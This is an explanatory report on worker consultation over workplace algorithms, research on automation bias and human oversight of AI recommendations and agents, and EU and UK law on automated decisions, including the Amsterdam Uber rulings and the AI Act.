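The crew member could not investigate the pattern alone, because he would need data about his colleagues. In Germany he might take the question to a works council, which employees elect to represent them within the firm. German works councils have strong legal rights to share in decisions about technology that can monitor performance or behaviour. A 2021 law also helps them hire outside experts on AI. This help matters because councils at an engineering company and a food-delivery company found algorithmic systems hard to understand and monitor, as Doellgast and colleagues report.

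Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, has some of the most detailed agreements. Management must consult the works council before buying new technology. A joint committee then judges the risk to employees, especially whether the software can track individuals, and decides whether formal negotiations are needed. Management may see performance figures only for groups of at least five employees. Employees can see their own figures and may show them to a team leader, but the team leader may not ask for them. The agreements also prohibit both software that analyses employees' emotions from their speech and automated decisions about staff without human oversight. An expert group drawn equally from the works council and the employer reviews how the company uses employee data.

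These terms would have changed a great deal for the British call-centre agents whose pay depended on scores they could not question. At Deutsche Telekom, even a manager who understands the software perfectly may not be allowed to see an individual agent's score.

Workers can also help to assess a system's likely effects before it arrives. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that an employer's assessment of the risks is not enough, because the employer has so much more power than the workers. It wants workers' representatives to help evaluate the risks and safeguards, and to help weigh workers' interests against cost and productivity. They could help to define the problem the software is meant to solve, choose the data, agree on what counts as fair, and set rules for monitoring and retraining the software. In a supermarket, for instance, cashiers could say which norms belong under "predictability"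 in the value hierarchy before an engineer settles on 14 days' notice.

IBM's German company and its works council agreed in 2020 to sort uses of AI by risk. The agreement permits low-risk uses, such as training recommendations that only the employee and supervisor can see. It requires extra supervision or negotiation for riskier uses, such as career planning, and bans automated decisions that immediately affect employees without human oversight. A council of AI experts and representatives of both sides hears employees' complaints and can correct the AI's recommendations.

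Works councillors at both companies thought the agreements had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about the systems. Because the councillors were judging their own agreements, an independent comparison with similar firms would be better evidence.

### Speed, cost and trade secrets

Employers can object that consultation delays useful technology. Robert Lisicki of Lewiatan, a Polish employers' confederation, welcomes attention to workers' protection but also stresses the strategic importance of supporting AI adoption and innovation, according to Otto in *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie*. Consultation takes time, but an agreement can limit how much. At Royal Mail in Britain, a 2020 agreement involves the union while a new technology is still a concept, then allows trials of up to 90 days against criteria set in advance.

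When an employer refuses to discuss these systems with workers, reaching agreement can take much longer. In 2019 IBM Japan introduced software that assessed employees on 40 items for use in salary reviews. A union asked the company to disclose all the items, the company refused, and the union complained to a labour relations commission in Tokyo. The union and the company did not settle until 2024.

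Anna Milanez's *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* (OECD, 2025) reports the best test of whether consultation hurts productivity, a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms with workers as participants. The researchers used a simulated algorithmic management system that they could alter in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how the system should operate and agreed on a design that, in their view, kept the firm's productivity gains and improved the workers' jobs.

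The result is encouraging because managers also had to accept the design. But it rests on participants' judgement of a simulation, and they might have judged the system differently after using it for a year. All three firms were in a country where works councils have unusually strong rights, so managers there may be more used to compromise. Milanez wants studies with more participants, in more sectors and countries. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, based on surveys in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, found that consultation was associated with better outcomes for workers. This is consistent with the experiment, but the outcomes may be better because employers who consult their staff are also better employers in other ways.

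Consultation may also save money. The works councillors in Germany thought that a standard procedure made a council less likely to oppose an expensive system after the company had paid for it. Employers also have doubts to resolve. Social Europe reports that 49% of employers in the October 2026 Eurobarometer did not trust AI or algorithmic systems with workforce decisions.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A company may have spent years developing an algorithm that competitors would like to copy, and workers who know every rule may learn to exploit them. The drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study understood the concern about competitors, and many would not share their own strategies for finding good fares. But workers can usually get what they need without seeing the code. The settlement at IBM Japan requires the company to tell the union how it uses AI in salary reviews and how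 this relates to the criteria in its wage rules. The Las Vegas housekeepers needed only records of their own work. Secrecy is also harder to justify for a rule that sets someone's pay, and an employer who fears that workers will exploit the rules may be measuring the wrong thing.

### Who takes part, and who decides?

Even a generous employer may consult workers too late. Social Europe argues that representatives who can only comment shortly before a system is installed have no meaningful influence. It says they should bargain over the system's introduction and design, and over any substantial change to it later. Bargaining over later changes is important because a supplier can alter software long after both sides have signed an agreement. The Culinary Union's 2018 contracts with 34 casino resorts addressed this by letting the union negotiate over new technology while the contracts were still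 running.

Workers who win early agreements about a new system can still lose influence later. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2025) studies a company whose managers had not set out to create a surveillance regime. According to Doellgast and colleagues, the company was in logistics, and its works council won agreements that stopped management from using the new system to cut jobs or raise targets. But workers had no continuing part in running the system, knowledge about the work became concentrated in it, and workers ended up with less power.

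Many workers have nobody to negotiate for them. Cazes, in work for the OECD, notes that union membership and coverage by collective agreements have declined in many member countries. Social Europe suggests joint committees for workplaces without a union, but employees who fear for their jobs may hesitate to challenge management. Outsourcing adds another difficulty, because decisions about workers' jobs can be made by a company that doesn't employ them. When the Korean bank KB decided to end contracts with two call-centre companies after introducing chatbots, 240 of the companies' agents stood to lose their jobs. Their union set up a protest tent outside the bank and won the support of politicians and the bank's regular staff, and the bank kept the contracts.

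Workers without a union can still investigate a system by pooling their data. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, built a tool for this and used it with 140 workers whose app had switched to an undisclosed pay formula. Average pay per order had gone up, but almost half of the workers had taken an unannounced pay cut. The audit gave them evidence but no right to make the company respond.

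The people who take part may also have interests that others don't share. Zhang and colleagues recruited their drivers through an advocacy organisation and online forums, and 19 of the 24 had driven for more than a year. Several of the 24 wanted Uber to reward long service instead of offering the best bonuses to newcomers. But earlier research found that 75% of drivers who complete at least one trip quit within a year, and most of them would lose from this change.

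Elected representatives have a better claim to speak for others, but they can miss problems too. The Japanese supermarket chain AEON uses software called Mr Smile to assess how staff smile and greet customers in its 240 stores. The union reported that no member had complained, and said it would intervene if staff felt pressured to smile. A cashier who dislikes having her smile scored might well keep quiet, particularly if her colleagues seem to enjoy collecting points. The union would learn more from an anonymous survey than from the absence of complaints.

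Finally, the employer often makes the final decision. Uber had no obligation to adopt anything the drivers designed, and Royal Mail's agreement allows a successful technology to be introduced only if the business case is approved. Stein (2023) complains that design research addresses workers' needs but neglects questions such as which social classes benefit from a technology. A better bonus scheme can make driving less stressful, but it does not reduce the company's domination of drivers.

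Doellgast and colleagues conclude that negotiations over AI work better when employers cannot easily escape them, for example by outsourcing, when workers have support for a collective voice, and when unions include the more vulnerable workers. Their evidence is a set of case studies, many based on interviews with unions, so it is better at showing how agreements succeed than how often they do. In 2018, technology was one of the three main issues over which the Culinary Union's members were willing to strike, and the union won the right to negotiate over it. In South Africa, by contrast, a labour court stopped a national strike that a bank workers' union had called in 2019 over job cuts and branch closures. The union later obtained severance pay, a raise and new posts for people who wanted to stay, but it could not bargain directly over introducing new technology.

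## Does human oversight work when it is tested?

The agreements at Deutsche Telekom and IBM in Germany forbid certain automated decisions about staff unless a person oversees them. This protects employees only if the overseer can recognise a bad recommendation and is willing to reject it. Psychologists have studied whether people do this reliably since at least the 1990s, and more recent experiments have tested it in hiring and lending. People have mostly done it less reliably than this protection requires.

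### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A recruiter makes an error of commission if she rejects a good applicant because the software scored him too low, and an error of omission if she overlooks a forged certificate because the software did not flag it.

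People may agree with a machine because it is usually right, so researchers need a stricter measure of automation bias than agreement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes one that counts how often people judge correctly at first and then switch to the machine's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The rates may be higher at work, where people often see the advice before forming their own opinion.

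Several things make it hard to check a machine well. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. Their skills can also fade, as seems to have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors. Employees may have to justify overruling the software but not agreeing with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that, where an employer counts how many cases each person finishes, overruling the software should not harm anyone's career. Overseers may also lack information about the machine's limits, or never learn how their earlier decisions turned out.

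The evidence is mixed on whether lack of time explains failures of oversight. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the effect of time pressure seems to depend on the task. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify. If so, giving a recruiter twice as long to look at an unexplained score of 82 may not help them judge it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

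*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, and others required officials to use their own discretion. The most demanding called for "meaningful" oversight, which usually meant that officials could overrule the algorithm, understood it, and considered all the relevant information.

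Green argued that people could not reliably do what any of these policies asked. Restricting fully automated decisions changes little in courts or child welfare, where a person already makes the final decision. Human discretion often fails too. Police in London judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges erred the other way, often overruling recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

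"Meaningful" oversight did not solve these problems. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine's output. Algorithms can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

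Green also argued that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. COMPAS scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replied that if a score may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway, there is no reason to use it. In Green's view, officials who trust an algorithm only because people will often overrule it should improve it or stop using it. Otherwise the agency leaders who chose the system can pass the blame to frontline staff, who become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

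Green supported the claim about people's abilities with many studies, though some used laypeople rather than officials. The claim about false security rests more on argument and a few cases, such as the one in Wisconsin. That claim is plausible, but he did not show that agencies with oversight rules adopt worse algorithms than agencies without them.

### Can professionals resist a biased recommendation?

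The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run a large experiment with people who hire and lend for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well.

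They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done, or how much that applicant had repaid. The researchers told everyone in the AI groups which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

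The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and against Italians.

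So people can ignore most of what a machine recommends and still pick up its bias. Users of the generic AI could see this bias on the screen, which showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, with a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether its decisions had been right.

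Adding up numbers is not much like a real job, and recruiters might resist discrimination more if they were going to meet the applicants. But the sample was large and made up of professionals, and the payments gave them a reason to choose carefully. The Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Can people notice a biased pattern?

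A University of Washington experiment found that people followed biased advice much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. A valid choice therefore had to include either both white candidates or both of the others.

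Participants first decided without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst, the results were as follows:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
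|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no racial preference on their own reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted the severe bias a little, but still followed it about nine times in ten. Rating the advice as poor gave participants limited protection, as those who did so were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the advice was severely biased against those candidates.

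These figures probably overstate how easily software can sway an experienced recruiter in an ordinary case. Most participants had at most moderate experience of hiring, and the four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't lower the quality of the candidates chosen. But having equally good candidates also makes the experiment realistic in an important way. Each deserved an interview, so nobody could have found a mistake in any single recommendation. The bias became visible only over many decisions, which a reviewer who handles one vacancy at a time doesn't see.

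The two experiments suggest that people do not defer to AI at a fixed rate. The Europeans compared applicants with visibly different characteristics and earned more if they chose well, while the Americans had a tight time limit and little to separate the candidates. In both experiments, however, giving people the power to reject biased advice did not remove the bias. This supports Green's claim about what overseers can do. The experiments did not test his claim about false security, because they did not look at how organisations decide which systems to buy.

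### Which remedies help?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reviews some studies in which explanations increased over-reliance and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. If software marks an applicant as lacking a driving licence and highlights the line where he says so, a recruiter can check this in seconds. She can't do the same if the explanation is that his tone of voice lowered his teamwork score, because she has nothing to check it against.

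*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment on parole decisions. But it measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which doesn't distinguish between agreeing with good and bad advice. The Joint Research Centre's participants also saw how gender affected each grade, but that was not enough to protect women.

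A more promising remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* calls this the best-studied countermeasure of its kind and cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that it reduced over-reliance. But people preferred and trusted designs that did not require it, so an employer who chooses software by asking staff which version they like will probably choose the less safe one. Deciding first also takes time, since the recruiter has to read the whole application before the software can help her.

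Training has produced weaker results. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before they read résumés. Many employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The shift appeared across the different kinds of advice, so it does not show that people had become better at spotting a biased recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, which seems better suited to the problem because it lets them practise disagreeing with the machine.

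Neither hiring experiment tested a lighter caseload or a second reviewer. A lighter caseload is necessary when people have no time to look at the evidence, but the mixed findings on time pressure suggest that it won't be sufficient. The value of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers are. Suppose each misses 40% of the software's mistakes. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same mistake only 16% of the time. If the same score misleads both, they may miss nearly the same 40%, and the employer will gain little by paying for a second review. The second reviewer should therefore judge the case without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision.

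Using another AI as the second reviewer doesn't guarantee independence either. *Trusting the Tool* examines language models that look for security flaws in software using a separate analysis program. It describes their deference to that program's evidence as asymmetric.

### One worker and sixteen agents

In all these experiments, a person judged one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent can work for hours before anyone sees the result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how long these tasks can be. METR's measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue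 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update added much longer tasks and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially.

A reviewer should remember that a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Real work also seems harder for agents than tests are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks agents can handle inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

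OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents used at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run them. A supervisor who learns to trust an agent on one kind of task could therefore easily trust it too much on another.

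Supervisors have a lot to check. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16. Each day, agents did about 46 hours of work per researcher, or 5.7 eight-hour days. If each hour of that work took six minutes to review, a researcher would spend more than four and a half hours a day reviewing it.

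It is much less clear how many mistakes people catch when they review this work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. An invented example shows how much the reviewer's skill matters. Suppose an agent fails at 54 of 100 tasks, and 27 of those failures look finished. If the reviewer accepts all the good work, rejects the obvious failures and catches 60% of the hidden ones, she will still approve about 11 faulty results along with the 46 good ones, so nearly one in five of the results she approves will be wrong.

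She may also be more confident in her judgement than she should be. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt strongly that they understood, but learned the least. A well-written report from an agent could have the same effect on the person who approves it.

People are still useful, particularly on tasks with no checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that a supervisor's time is better spent checking whether an agent is doing the right task and whether the result is useful than rereading every line. Under Baum and colleagues' normative agenda, she would settle some of this before the agent starts, though the agenda would not help her find a mistake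 in the finished code.

### Can a reviewer make a good system worse?

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who intervene too little, but people can also intervene too much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most professionals would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either AI. They overruled the AI so often that those who had one earned no more than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

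The risk that human review will lower accuracy grows as systems improve. A reviewer might correct 60% of a system's mistakes but also wrongly reverse 5% of its good decisions. If the system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, she corrects 60 and wrongly reverses 45, which raises the total to 915. If it gets 980 right, she corrects only 12 and wrongly reverses 49, so the total falls to 943. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better system makes fewer mistakes for her to correct and more good decisions that she might reverse.

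This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they often aren't. An employer might accept several unnecessary delays to prevent one wrongful dismissal. The result also depends on what counts as a good decision. The generic AI in the European experiment predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, partly because it used gender and nationality. A professional who overruled it to avoid discriminating might have been right to do so, even if they lost money.

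People can also overrule a machine well. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect or abuse, and an evaluation that Green mentions found that they overrode many of its errors. Such staff may hear things from a caller that the algorithm has no record of. The professionals in the European experiment also thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, but they were given only the six characteristics that the generic AI used, so they had little to add except their own preferences.

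### When does oversight only move the blame?

A reviewer is most likely to improve a decision when she has relevant information that the system lacks. A store manager who knows that a cashier was late because of a flooded road can correct an automated warning, provided that head office doesn't penalise her for doing so. She is much less useful if she has only the attendance figures that the software used. Even with good information about each case, she can't detect a bias spread over thousands of cases in other stores. Someone at head office has to compare the results for different groups and have the power to change or withdraw the system.

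Suppose a firm employed 100 recruiters who behaved like the participants in the University of Washington's experiment. Each could honestly defend every choice, because every chosen candidate was qualified, yet together they would reproduce the software's racial preferences almost exactly. If the firm blamed the recruiters for making the final decisions, it would be blaming people who never saw the pattern. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability and authority, most of it would belong to whoever bought the software and failed to check its overall results.

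Green wanted the law to move from individual to institutional oversight. Before an agency used an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that its staff could oversee that algorithm effectively, and then get public approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system. It also allows for oversight working in one job and not in another, as the evidence suggests.

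An employer could gather some of that evidence cheaply by testing reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, including 20 wrong recommendations, and giving them only their usual time. It would need to count both the bad recommendations they caught and the good ones they reversed, and compare the result with the system working alone. If reviewers caught 18 of the 20 and reversed few good recommendations, the employer could reasonably hold them responsible for careless reviewing. If they caught only two, the employer would know that its safeguard didn't work and could not fairly blame whoever missed the next mistake.

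## What does the law require of human control at work?

The law seldom requires employers to test their reviewers like this. Most rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part, and leave courts and regulators to decide how much that person had to do.

### Decisions by software alone

The European Union's general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives fully automated recruitment as an example of such a decision. A company may still make one if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company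 relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Many other jurisdictions have copied this arrangement. Green counted 19 policies that restricted solely automated decisions, and 12 of them gave people a right to human review after the decision. Because the review comes afterwards, a courier, for example, may lose several weeks' pay before it happens.

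The word "solely" weakens the rule because, if software recommends a dismissal and a manager clicks to approve it, the company can say that the manager decided. Europe's data-protection authorities try to prevent this with guidelines that require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note. The authorities did not say how a court should recognise such a person.

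### Two reviewers in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to answer that question on 4 April 2023, when it decided three linked cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, brought the cases in support of a driver in Portugal and members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) in Britain.

In one case, Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, three drivers received messages that gave no details of the alleged fraud, while the fourth driver's message described the behaviour. Uber told all four that its decision was final. The drivers argued that software alone had made the decision, that they had lost a vital source of income, and that they had had no chance to reply. They also wanted an explanation under Article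 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

Uber replied that its software only raised a suspicion, using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team in Krakow then investigated, under instructions to consider facts the software had not reported. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, as the law firm De Clercq notes in its summary of the first trial. The lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim.

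The appeal court reversed that decision for three of the drivers. It found that Uber had not shown how the reviewers influenced the result or what qualifications or knowledge they had, though it did not find that they had never opened the files. Nobody had spoken to these three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures of drivers who had discussed a temporary block on their account with the risk team before a final decision. In the translation that Worker Info Exchange quotes in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), the evidence did not show that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

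The court ruled against the driver whose message had described the behaviour. Uber said someone had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The court therefore gave one conversation more weight than the agreement of two specialists. This makes some sense, because a driver accused of taking a detour to raise the fare may know that the road was closed, and a reviewer who sees only the software's data would not find out. But a company could interview every driver and still do whatever the software recommended. To detect that, a court would need to know how often the interviews changed the outcome. The judgment at least makes such figures relevant, and it put Uber at a disadvantage for having none.

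### What must a company explain?

In the other two cases, six Uber drivers asked how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated average ratings, and three Ola drivers asked how Ola used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. The court granted most of these requests. A single fare makes little difference to a driver, but the court reasoned that successive pricing decisions together determine what drivers can earn and so affect them considerably. This reasoning matters for algorithmic management in general, which consists largely of small decisions.

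Both companies said that an explanation would expose trade secrets. The court held that this did not justify withholding everything, because the companies could disclose part of the information. They had to reveal which factors their systems used and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice has since set a similar standard, which requires that people receive enough information to check that a decision was accurate and to see how the method led to the result.

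Metikoš calls the Amsterdam rulings a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data-protection authority had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam rulings, a company that adds a genuine reviewer escapes both the restriction on using its algorithm and the duty to explain it to workers, even if the decision was based mostly on the algorithm's output.

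In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers who won their case the explanation they were due. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind the automated part of the decisions.

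### When nobody looks at all

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824.99 million, after a complaint that France's Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, says that Uber's system suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, without any human involvement.

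Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent closures and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions, which also stopped drivers from earning.

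The regulator's finding rests on the complete absence of a human, so it would be hard to apply to a company that had put even one reviewer in the process. Article 22 works best when no human was involved. How well it works against a company with a weak reviewer depends on what a court can learn about the reviewer's work.

Most of the drivers in the 2023 cases worked in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened the law. Companies may now make most solely automated decisions by default. *Unequal Uncertainty* explains that they must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The act counts a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and lets a minister define what is meaningful.

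### What the AI Act adds, and when

While Article 22 covers how a decision is made, the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates how companies build and prepare the system beforehand. It treats many uses of AI at work as high-risk, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, and task allocation based on behaviour or personal traits.

Article 14 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, such as an employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the provider's instructions, and to keep the system's logs.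 An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them.

These duties come close to the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. But they set no limit on how many cases one person may review in a day. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggests that warning people about bias is not enough to make them resist it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an employer can meet both articles and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The AI Act covers what the provider and employer set up, but a well-trained overseer with full authority may still approve everything. The argument relies on a ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. On this view, workers benefit from two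 separate tests, one for the preparation and one for what actually happened. That seems right, since an employer could fail either test while passing the other.

Employers do not yet have to meet the AI Act's test. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the amendment's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by the new date will fall under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A call centre in Lyon that installs scoring software before that date and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to comply with Articles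 14 and 26 for that software.

Since February 2025 the act has banned AI that recognises emotions in the workplace, with limited exceptions. The ban could affect software that infers a call-centre agent's mood from her voice.

Employers are also unlikely to avoid the high-risk rules simply by having a person formally make the final decision. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much a system actually influences employment decisions.

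### Platform workers' right to a human decision

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further than either of these laws, but only for people who find work through digital platforms. Its rules on algorithms cover decisions that software "supports" as well as those it makes, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve the software's output. The rules protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees.

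Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing their job. They need this protection as well as training, because a reviewer at a delivery company may see that the software is wrong and still approve its decision if her manager counts how often she disagrees.

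If a platform's overseers find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. This duty is closer to Green's institutional oversight than having a reviewer correct one case at a time.

Article 10 also says that a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Article 11 then gives workers several rights to answers:

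| What the platform must provide | Time limit |
|---|---|
| An explanation of any significant decision that software made or supported | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for closing an account, refusing payment or changing someone's contractual status | No later than the day the decision takes effect |
| A written reply to a request for review | Two weeks from the request |
| Correction of a decision that infringes someone's rights, or compensation if correction is impossible | For correction, two weeks from the decision |

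Read literally, the last two deadlines are inconsistent. If a courier asks for a review three days after losing her account, the platform may take until day 17 to reply, but it should have corrected any infringement by day 14.

The platform must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the reasons with her. If these rules had applied in 2020, the three Uber drivers who won in court would have received written reasons at once and could have demanded a reply within two weeks, instead of having to sue for an explanation.

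The rule on account closures still has a gap, because it requires "a human being" but not expressly one of the trained and protected overseers. A platform might train six overseers to examine its systems and have a junior employee confirm the closures. If that employee only clicks "confirm", the directive, read together with Article 22 of the GDPR, should rule this out, but a court might again have to decide what the employee did. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary changes in pay or the allocation of jobs, which software may continue to handle alone if the GDPR allows it.

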